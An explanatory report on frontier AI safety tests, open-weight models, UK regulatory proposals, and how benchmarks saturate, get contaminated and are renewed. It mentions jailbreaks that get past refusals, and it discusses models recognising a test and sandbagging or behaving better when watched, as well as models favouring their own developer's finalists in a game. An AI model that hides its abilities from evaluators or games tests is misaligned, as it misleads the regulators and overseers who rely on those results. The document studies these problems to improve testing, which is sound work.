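# Frontier AI safety tests that keep pace with capabilities, and their burden on open-weight developers

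## Safety tests, open-weight models and the 2024 recommendation to the UK government

A frontier AI safety test checks whether one of the most capable general-purpose AI models could help someone do serious harm, and whether the developer's protections would prevent it. AI companies test their own models, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test many of them again. In February 2024 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, asked the government to make such tests compulsory for the riskiest models. The committee wanted tests that could adapt as the technology changed. It also wanted them to leave room for competitors, particularly developers who publish their models for anyone to download, but a testing regime can easily meet one of these aims without meeting the other.

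### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For example, *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used 60 photographs from three IKEA furniture builds. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. A benchmark is easy to repeat and tests every model the same way, but it covers only the tasks in the set.

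In a capability evaluation, testers try hard to make a model perform a task, to learn the most it can do. One such test, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, used it in July 2026 with the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (CAISSI since a second renaming in 2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average in ten attempts and completed the whole attack once. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes had the US models' outer safeguards switched off because refusals would have hidden what the models could do.

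The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because the institute did no tuning specific to them. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may be incapable or the testers may have stopped too soon. But The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3's one success shows only that it can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access, not that it could get through a bank's defences.

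A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring protect against misuse. CAISI (2026) put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it blocked fewer of them than the US models used for comparison. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7, from the US company Anthropic, refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not complete that part of the test. Safeguards can thus interfere with measuring capability, so anyone reading a test result needs to know whether the safeguards were on.

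### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines, inspect it and train it further. AISI lists several benefits: no data goes back to the developer, users can adapt the model to a particular job, nobody else can change or retire their copy, and researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights.

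An open-weight release discloses less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the standard open-source definition requires. Outsiders can therefore inspect the finished model without fully learning how the developer made it. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the Lords committee that he would learn nothing from looking at billions of raw weights, and that the useful question is what information a tester needs.

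Publishing a model's weights also takes away the developer's control over it. A company that runs a closed model can monitor for misuse, ban users, repair filters or withdraw the model. AISI notes that open-weight developers lose these options permanently, and that users can often reverse the training that taught the model to refuse. AISI needed only a few repeated attempts to get past refusals by DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. A website can stop hosting the weights, but people who have already downloaded them keep their copies.

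Closed models are vulnerable too. The Next Web cites work by the nonprofit Far.ai, which found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics) in closed models from xAI and Google. Those companies can patch their models, so a test after release can still lead to a repair. With an open-weight model, the test before publication is the last one that can change what people download.

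### Who publishes open-weight models, and how far they trail

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, including Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). France has Mistral AI. In the United States, Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model with open weights on 1 December 2026 and compared it with rivals including Meta's Muse Spark Open. Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some models but keep their strongest ones closed. People use open models heavily. Mozilla, an advocate of openness, counted eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese-built, among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

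The Lords committee's term "open access provider" can refer to Amazon or to the Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training data. A compulsory test that would be a minor burden for Amazon could stop the consortium's project.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts old and new models on one scale, and measures the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. Epoch AI used a looser rule, under which an open model has caught up once an older closed model is no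 longer significantly better, and found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. The average rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch's estimate for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on hacking ability alone.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
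|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available on each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

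The true gap may be wider than the shorter figures suggest. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed labs do not always release their best models. Amazon's launch figures fit the first point. Amazon reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a common software-engineering benchmark, ahead of the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own business, which it kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon had an incentive to make Ergo look good, so its report that Ergo trailed Opus 5.5 by about 20 points is more believable.

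A general ranking is also a poor guide to dangerous abilities. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best US models in tests of front-end coding (writing the visible parts of websites). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found that it was well behind those models at attacking networks.

Still, the lag is under a year on all these measures. AISI had put the cyber gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, before the narrower estimate of July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December, found that the gap had broadly held since July while cyber abilities had risen. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June. A dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model is therefore likely to be available for download some months later, without the closed developer's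 protections. If a regulator revised its tests only once a year, that whole interval could pass between revisions.

### The recommendation of February 2024

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, proposes compulsory safety tests, drawing on an inquiry with 41 expert witnesses. At the time, testing depended on agreements that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had made in 2023 to give the UK government early access to their models. The committee welcomed these agreements but thought it naive to expect them to be enough in the long term. A company's leaders could change overnight, as the recent turmoil at OpenAI had shown, and the UK had no testing agreement with any Chinese firm, although China was likely to produce highly capable models. Judging by Chinese firms' current lead in open-weight models, the committee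 was right about China.

In paragraph 216, the committee considered which models count as "high-risk high-impact" and so need testing. It listed five possible criteria: the model's size, the computing power behind it, its cost, its general capability, and its capability in a specific area of risk. The committee admitted that "None is a perfect predictor". It thought capability was probably the key measure but also the most difficult one, and suggested a combination of factors that would change with the technology. Capability is difficult partly because it can be measured only by testing, while a developer can state size, computing power and cost without running a safety test. A rule based on capability alone would therefore require some testing of a model to decide whether the model needs testing.

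Paragraph 217 is about the pass mark, the result at which a developer must add safeguards, delay a model or withhold it. Adriano Koshiyama, who ran the AI auditing company Holistic AI, had told the committee that metrics are fairly easy to choose but that people fight over the bounds of acceptability. The committee wanted civil society involved in that argument, to keep the benchmarks fair and to guard against regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the firms they govern.

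The recommendations themselves fill paragraphs 218 to 220. The government should develop mandatory safety tests for high-risk high-impact models and expect to see the results. It should have clearly defined powers to make developers comply with safety recommendations, to suspend a release and, where there is a credible threat to public safety, to order a market recall or tell a platform to take a model down. The committee then made three demands on the metrics:

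- They should be a combination that can adapt to fast-moving changes.
- The AI Safety Institute should develop them through engagement with industry, regulators and civil society.
- They must not "impose undue market barriers, particularly to open access providers".

The committee never said what would make a barrier "undue", and a cost that is trivial compared with the price of training a large model may be ruinous for a university group that adapts one. The recall power also works poorly for open weights, because a take-down notice can remove a model from a hosting site but not the copies already downloaded. Only the power to suspend a release before publication has real force. The government published its response on 2 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023).

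### The evidence on open developers

On 8 November 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held a hearing on the worry about market barriers, recorded in its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The chair, Baroness Stowell, opened by saying she wanted to understand a concern among supporters of open source that testing requirements might create barriers to new entrants and entrench big tech.

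Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, wanted more testing, done continuously and with many more people taking part. He argued that openness helps because outsiders can find faults and fix them. But he warned that if a formal process became extremely onerous, it would favour "only the few people who can afford to pass these tests". He added that the industry had no standard way of evaluating these models, so nobody could yet say how burdensome a sensible process would be.

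Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, said that risk assessment before release is necessary but that some risks show up only in use. Asked who should set the criteria, she said no single organisation, however large or well resourced, has all the perspectives and expertise needed to analyse a system. She wanted government to build its own capacity risk by risk, with outside auditors working alongside it. Her answers make a strong case for involving many parties, but also for a more elaborate process, which is what Draief feared.

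Other testimony suggested that testing need not favour incumbents. When the chair asked McDermid about this, he said he thought independent testing would encourage competition if the results appeared on a scale that people could understand. He compared it to published car safety ratings, which manufacturers strive to improve. Koshiyama had found open-source models much easier to audit than closed ones, because the auditor already has everything they need and doesn't have to negotiate with a company's IT department. Both witnesses had a stake or a professional leaning, and Koshiyama's business sold audits. McDermid's analogy is also weaker than it looks, because a test of a frontier AI model may not stay useful for years as a car crash test does.

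To keep a test useful, testers have to renew it often and probe deeply each time, because a shallow attempt understates what a model can do. AISI's new networks of December 2026 had stronger defences than the earlier ones, and experts have to design such networks before anyone can run a model through them. This specialist labour is expensive, as is the computing time for repeated long runs. Making tests more adaptive is therefore likely to raise the cost of each round, which makes it harder for a regulator to keep that cost from falling on a small developer that gives its model away.

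## Telling when a safety test no longer measures anything

New tests are expensive, so a regulator will want to keep an old one for as long as it works. But a test that no longer works still produces scores, so someone has to look for signs that it has failed. The most obvious is saturation, where the best models score so close together that the test no longer distinguishes them. Another is contamination, where the questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Some questions were also faulty from the start, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

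| Fault | Sign | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The top models differ by no more than chance would produce | Stops rising even if ability grows |
| Contamination | Models can recite answers that the tester never gave them | Too high |
| Faulty questions | Strong models keep failing the same questions, and experts disagree with the marking | Too low if the marking is strict, too high if it is lax |
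| Test recognition | The model's reasoning mentions a test, or its behaviour changes when the clues are gone | Makes the model look weaker or better behaved than it is |

### When a difference is only noise

Suppose two models take a test of 200 questions. One gets 192 right (96%) and the other 196 (98%). Whether the gap means anything depends on its standard error, the typical size of the variation due to chance. For scores p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the number of standard errors between them is

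z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For scores of 96% and 98%, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 percentage points, so z is 1.2. Statisticians usually require at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. If the scores were 55% and 65%, the standard error would be 4.9 points and z would be 2.05, just above the threshold. The formula treats the two scores as independent, although both models answer the same questions. Comparing the models question by question can often detect smaller differences, but it would not make the gap between 96% and 98% statistically significant. Even if the better model answered the same questions correctly as the other, plus four more, chance would produce a four-to-nil split one time in eight.

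Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a measure of saturation on this formula and applied it to 60 text benchmarks, most of them from AI developers' own reports, in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest the test allows in practice. If the scores bunch together well below that level, they say the benchmark has stagnated, and a new generation of models may spread them out again.

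The study's saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error. The index is 1 when the models are level and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The study counts 0.7 or more as high saturation, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level and 14 reached 0.9. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, giving an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test with 2,500 questions, the best and fifth-best models were 11.4 points apart and the index was 0.22.

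The figure of 29 is less certain than it looks. The study calculates standard errors using the square root of n, the number of questions, instead of n itself, because very large benchmarks would otherwise have tiny standard errors and almost never count as saturated. This treats a 200-question test as if it had 14 questions. The gap between scores of 55% and 65% then shrinks from 2.05 standard errors to 0.55, and a benchmark with that gap among its top scores would count as highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used n itself, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although most moved to a neighbouring one and the ranking barely changed. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence about how many are saturated. A regulator who wants to know whether one model really beat another should use the ordinary formula.

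The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to avoid contamination, scored 0.99 on the index even though its top scores were only about 79%.

### What makes a test last

A benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. On the study's measure, 43% of benchmarks under two years old had saturated, against 55% of those over five years old, although the age trend on its own was not statistically significant. Larger tests take longer to saturate partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

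Expert curation seems to slow saturation, since expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The evidence is not strong, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and MATH-500 is itself an expert-written test in the study's data.

Keeping the test set private made no detectable difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit, but newer results are consistent with its finding. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Secrecy protects a test from contamination, but models can still get better at the skill it tests. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice, and multilingual tests held up better mainly because they were newer.

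These findings weaken the case for writing particular benchmarks into law. In their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar and Reuel warn that fixed lists in governance may be especially vulnerable, because regulators often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks go stale. If two in five benchmarks saturate before they are two years old, part of a list could be useless before the law takes effect. Akhtar and Reuel describe a saturated benchmark with known faults as the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a capability question is settled. A rule could avoid the problem by requiring that any test in use still separates current models, without naming the test.

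### Contaminated and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI software engineering. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The model gets the issue report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

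The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out. The faulty problems come to about 82, or 16% of the full set. A skilled model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, so the best models were already close to the real ceiling.

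OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Another model judged how much they revealed. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some of the tasks. Google's model did so given only the task's identification number. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it does not estimate how much contamination raised any model's score.

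The two faults make each other worse. If a hidden test requires a name that nobody could guess, the surest way to pass is to remember it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a later version of the software that included the unmentioned parameter. The last few points on the scale reflected exposure to the answers more than skill.

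OpenAI told other developers to use a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated from a new audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Human reviewers found one such fault, tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, in 9.4% of the benchmark. Some faults lower scores and others raise them, so a regulator can't correct for faulty tasks by adding a fixed allowance to every score.

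OpenAI has a stake in which benchmarks the industry uses, but others can check its published examples of the faults and recited answers because the problems are public.

### Models that recognise a test

GPT-5.2's reasoning on one of the contaminated problems ended with the words "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI published this as a sign of contamination, but it also suggests that the reasoning took account of how the work would be graded. That does little harm in a coding test, because the model's output is still aimed at passing.

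A model that suspects it is being tested could greatly distort the results of a safety test. If it refuses dangerous requests only when it suspects a test, it will look safer than it is, and if it holds back on dangerous tasks, it will look less capable. Both errors make a regulator more likely to approve the model. Unlike saturation, this fault doesn't show in the scores, so testers have to examine the model's behaviour. They can search its reasoning for remarks about tests, run the same task with and without the obvious clues, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. An undefended network, like the one in AISI's The Last Ones, may itself be a clue that the model is being tested.

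Neither check is conclusive. A model can detect a test without any mention of it in its output, and outside testers often can't see any of a closed model's reasoning. Open-weight models are easier to examine because anyone can record their full reasoning and train them further on a task to check for hidden abilities.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game when the test came out in March 2026, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November.

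Both models got these scores on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. The standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI had already found that these two settings raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize responded that it used a standard setup to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported.

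Both sides have a point. A tester who wants to rank models should give them all the same setup, but one who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should use whatever setup makes it perform best, because people who misuse models will do the same.

The setup also determines whether a test appears saturated. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but all six fell between 96.7% and 99.9% on the adapted setup. A regulator who looked only at the standard scores would have thought the test was far from saturated.

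ARC-AGI-3 does not test for anything dangerous, but some tests of dangerous abilities are also becoming too easy to measure progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. On a harder test called ExploitGym, the new model scored 42.4%, up from 30.3%. Of the two tests, only ExploitGym can still register an improvement in the next model.

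### Why saturation is worse for safety tests

Saturation of an ordinary benchmark can be good news, since the models may have mastered the task. Developers use safety tests, however, to set an upper bound on what a model can do. If a model fails at tasks that are easier than the dangerous one, it is presumably too weak for the dangerous one as well. A low score can therefore support the claim that a model is safe to release, provided the testers tried hard to bring out its abilities.

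A high score on an easy test does not show that a model is dangerous. A model that answers every question in a basic virology quiz may or may not be able to help someone make a weapon, because making one is much harder than answering the quiz. Once a model saturates such a test, its developer can no longer use it to argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. A regulator should record the result as missing evidence, not as a pass or a fail.

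Anthropic ran into this problem in early 2026. Its safety policy has a level called ASL-4, which requires stronger protections, and the company had used tests to show that its earlier models had not reached that level. Claude Opus 4.6 got top marks on those tests. Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said that the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. They knew the model and the work well, but outsiders have good reason to want better evidence because the researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

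METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could no longer set a tight upper bound on what Opus 4.6 can do. METR measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. It estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 60 hours. The model already succeeded at more than 80% of METR's tasks, and only about a dozen remained that the best models could not do reliably.

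One alternative is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. It measures the danger more directly than a quiz does, but it can take months, and only about two months separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. Harder tests also take time to write, and models may saturate them before they are finished. If models keep improving, an accurate test will eventually show that one of them is dangerous, and a developer cannot change that result by measuring better.

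### Using the transcripts of a saturated test

A saturated test may still provide some useful information. The score records only whether a model got the right answer, but the transcript shows how the model reached it, including its reasoning and the commands it ran. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a paper by researchers at LASR Labs, UK AISI and other institutions, examines whether correct answers alone can show which models are more capable.

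The researchers simulated saturation with existing models and benchmarks. They grouped the models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest models in the older group all got it right. The researchers measured each newer model's true ability on the remaining, harder questions, using a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. They then tried to predict that ability from the newer model's correct answers to the saturated questions.

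Pairwise judging worked best. A language model reads two correct transcripts for the same question, one from an older model of known ability and one from a newer model, and judges which came from the more capable model. Many such comparisons place the newer model on the scale. Across 16 models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the method's average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older group. Neither scoring transcripts one at a time nor measuring features such as their length reliably beat the baseline.

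The baseline is weak, however. New models are usually better than the average of those from the previous six months, so a forecaster who extended the trend would probably beat it too. The improvement was also statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where a model works through many steps and leaves a long record.

Hiding the models' reasoning more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science, so the method is particularly suitable for open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can record. Even without the reasoning, it beat the baseline on coding for all six closed models tested.

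The method failed in early 2025, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, entered the study. Judging them against models from late 2024 underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, on a scale where the best model in the study improved by about 1.5 units in that half-year. This kind of error is especially dangerous for safety because the estimates were far too low just as ability jumped.

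The results were also weaker when the saturation was more complete. Under the three-model rule, weaker models could still fail some of the "saturated" questions. When the researchers kept only the questions that every model in the comparison had answered correctly, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% of the baseline's error to 49%. It was 19% of the baseline's error in coding and 40% in cybersecurity, but in science it was 18% higher than the baseline's.

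The judging cost between $55 and $105 for each half-year's models, so a regulator could afford to run it on every saturated coding or cyber test and use the results to decide which tests to replace first. But given the failure of early 2025, a low estimate from this method would be a poor reason to clear a new model for release.

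## Building tests that can be renewed and still compared

The usual remedy for a worn-out test is to write new questions, but the new scores are then hard to compare with the old ones. If a model scored 88% on last year's version and 50% on this year's, nobody can tell from the percentages alone whether the model got worse or the questions got harder. A regulator who has tied a legal duty to a score needs to know which. Examiners of students have the same problem, and AI testers have borrowed the mathematics they use to address it.

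### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory gives ability and difficulty separate numbers. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model gets an item (a question or task) right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of success, P, is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises around that point.

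When a = 1, a model of ability 2 scores 88% on items of difficulty 0 and 50% on items of difficulty 2. Testers can detect this difference in difficulty with anchor items, which they carry over unchanged from one version to the next. If the model still gets 88% of the anchors right but only 50% of the new items, the new items must be harder. The logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), equals a(θ − b), which is 2 for a score of 88% and 0 for a score of 50%, so the new items are 2 units harder than the anchors.

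A tester can also use the formula to work out how many items a test needs. The information from one item is a²P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an item at the model's own level and 0.105 for an item two units easier. One well-matched item is worth 2.4 of the easy ones. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, which gives these figures for items with a = 1:

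| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 45 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 57 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 106 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 246 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1,672 |

A saturated test is in the bottom row. A perfect score is worse, because the best-fitting estimate of ability is then infinite. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench gives a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound.

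Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so testers give the items to many models and estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit the answers. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro with 35 models and 16 benchmarks, using a simpler version of the formula in which every item has the same discrimination. It reports ability in points, and each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which prevented it from picking the ones that suited a conclusion. But it weighted five domains equally, and a regulator who cares mainly about hacking would want different weights.

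The method works best with many test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks have far more items than human exams and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may cluster. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, had this problem with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They picked the 25 items that discriminated best among half of their models, but those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. A statistical correction for small samples raised this to 68%.

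### Where the new items come from

LiveBench, a general test of skills such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, uses dated releases. Its questions are based on recent material, such as mathematics competitions and news articles, and answers are marked against known solutions. A model trained before the material appeared cannot have memorised it, but later models may have, so the test keeps needing new questions. Fresh questions do not prevent saturation either, since the top models had level scores on LiveBench despite its updates. The approach is also hard to apply to tests of dangerous abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that objective marking is harder in open-ended safety tasks. Bioweapons tests also lack a regular public source of new questions like the yearly mathematics competitions.

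Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, collected questions from people who tried to make a current model fail. Writers saw the model's answer to each question at once. If the model was wrong and other people confirmed the right answer, the question joined the set. Researchers then trained a stronger model and started another round. This kept the questions hard, but they were chosen because the target model got them wrong, so its score was not comparable with the scores of other models. As models improve, the method also needs people who are harder to find and more expensive to hire.

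Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, had a language model do the writing. Their system generates tests of four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, getting facts right and protecting private data. For harmful requests, it works like this:

1. A language model proposes topics that the existing items cover poorly.
2. The system retrieves real cases from a public database of AI incidents, and the language model writes harmful requests from them.
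3. Automatic checks discard requests that fall outside the subject of the test, have a label that the source does not support, or are badly written.
4. Three small open-weight models answer the remaining requests, and their results steer the next round towards a useful difficulty.
5. A larger panel answers everything. The system then selects a varied set of difficult requests that differ from those in the old test, and gives most weight to requests that some models handle safely and others don't.

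Two people checked 200 items from the harmful-request test, and their labels matched each other and the system's on 93.5% of them. Deniz and colleagues also ran the whole process three times to see whether fresh items would change the ranking. On average, two runs ranked 97% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 87% for factual questions, because most of the models had similar scores.

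However, a stable ranking doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable across versions. If every new version were ten points harder for all models, the ranking would stay the same, but a fixed pass mark would become much stricter. Deniz and colleagues leave a full item response calibration to future work. Their system also selected requests that models tend to get wrong, so its results don't estimate how often a model would help with ordinary misuse. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, refused fewer than 70% of the generated requests after scoring at least 93% on older tests.

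A contest between models needs no question bank. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models with anonymous names play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, they talk privately, make a pitch to the group and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose a winner from the last two. Murphy gives each model a skill number, and a model's chance of winning is its number divided by the sum for all seven players. After 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 led with 5.64 and GPT-5.2 was second with 3.10, so GPT-5.5 would win about 64% of contests between the two.

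A contest has no maximum score, because a better model can always beat the current leader. But its scores measure only relative skill, so if every model became twice as good at manipulating the others, the scores would not change and a regulator would miss the increase. Old models therefore have to keep playing, as anchor items do in a test, yet Murphy dropped some because they played badly, cost too much or had unreliable providers. Open-weight models make better anchors because no developer can withdraw them. The players also act as judges, and Murphy found that they were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer.

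### Measuring difficulty in hours

METR's time horizon takes its measure of difficulty from people. METR has skilled workers do each task and records how long they take, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve like the item response formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a = 1 and a horizon of 12 hours, the model would complete 88% of three-hour tasks, since three hours is 12 hours halved twice.

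Difficulty is measured by how long people take, so it does not depend on which models took the test, and testers can add a new task as soon as someone has timed it. But timing is expensive. If three experts each spend 40 hours on a task, the tester pays for 120 hours of skilled work to add that one task. The measured time also depends on who the experts are, because someone who already knows a piece of software will fix it faster than a newcomer.

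*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) reports that METR was using version 1.1 of the measure in August 2026. METR had too few hard tasks to set a tight upper bound for Claude Opus 4.6, and this shortage matters even more for the stronger models released since.

Costa also checked whether the change from version 1.0 to 1.1 altered the scale, using seven models tested on both. If one model's time horizon was double another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. This made progress look about 20% faster on the new version, though with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. METR had measured time horizons for 26 of the 62 models in Costa's sample, but for none of the 35 open-weight ones. A regulator who wanted to use this measure for open-weight releases would therefore have to pay for most of the runs.

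### Choosing items to suit the model

An adaptive test gives each model the items that yield the most information about it. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the computer starts with an ability estimate of 0 and picks the item whose difficulty is closest to that estimate. After each answer it updates the estimate, finds the five most informative items left and picks one at random to avoid overusing one kind of item. It stops when the standard error is small enough, but never before 30 items or after 500. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, 41 items gave nearly the same ability estimates as all 5,600. Li and colleagues set up the test using results from more than 3,000 models, far more than a regulator would have for a secret test of weapons knowledge.

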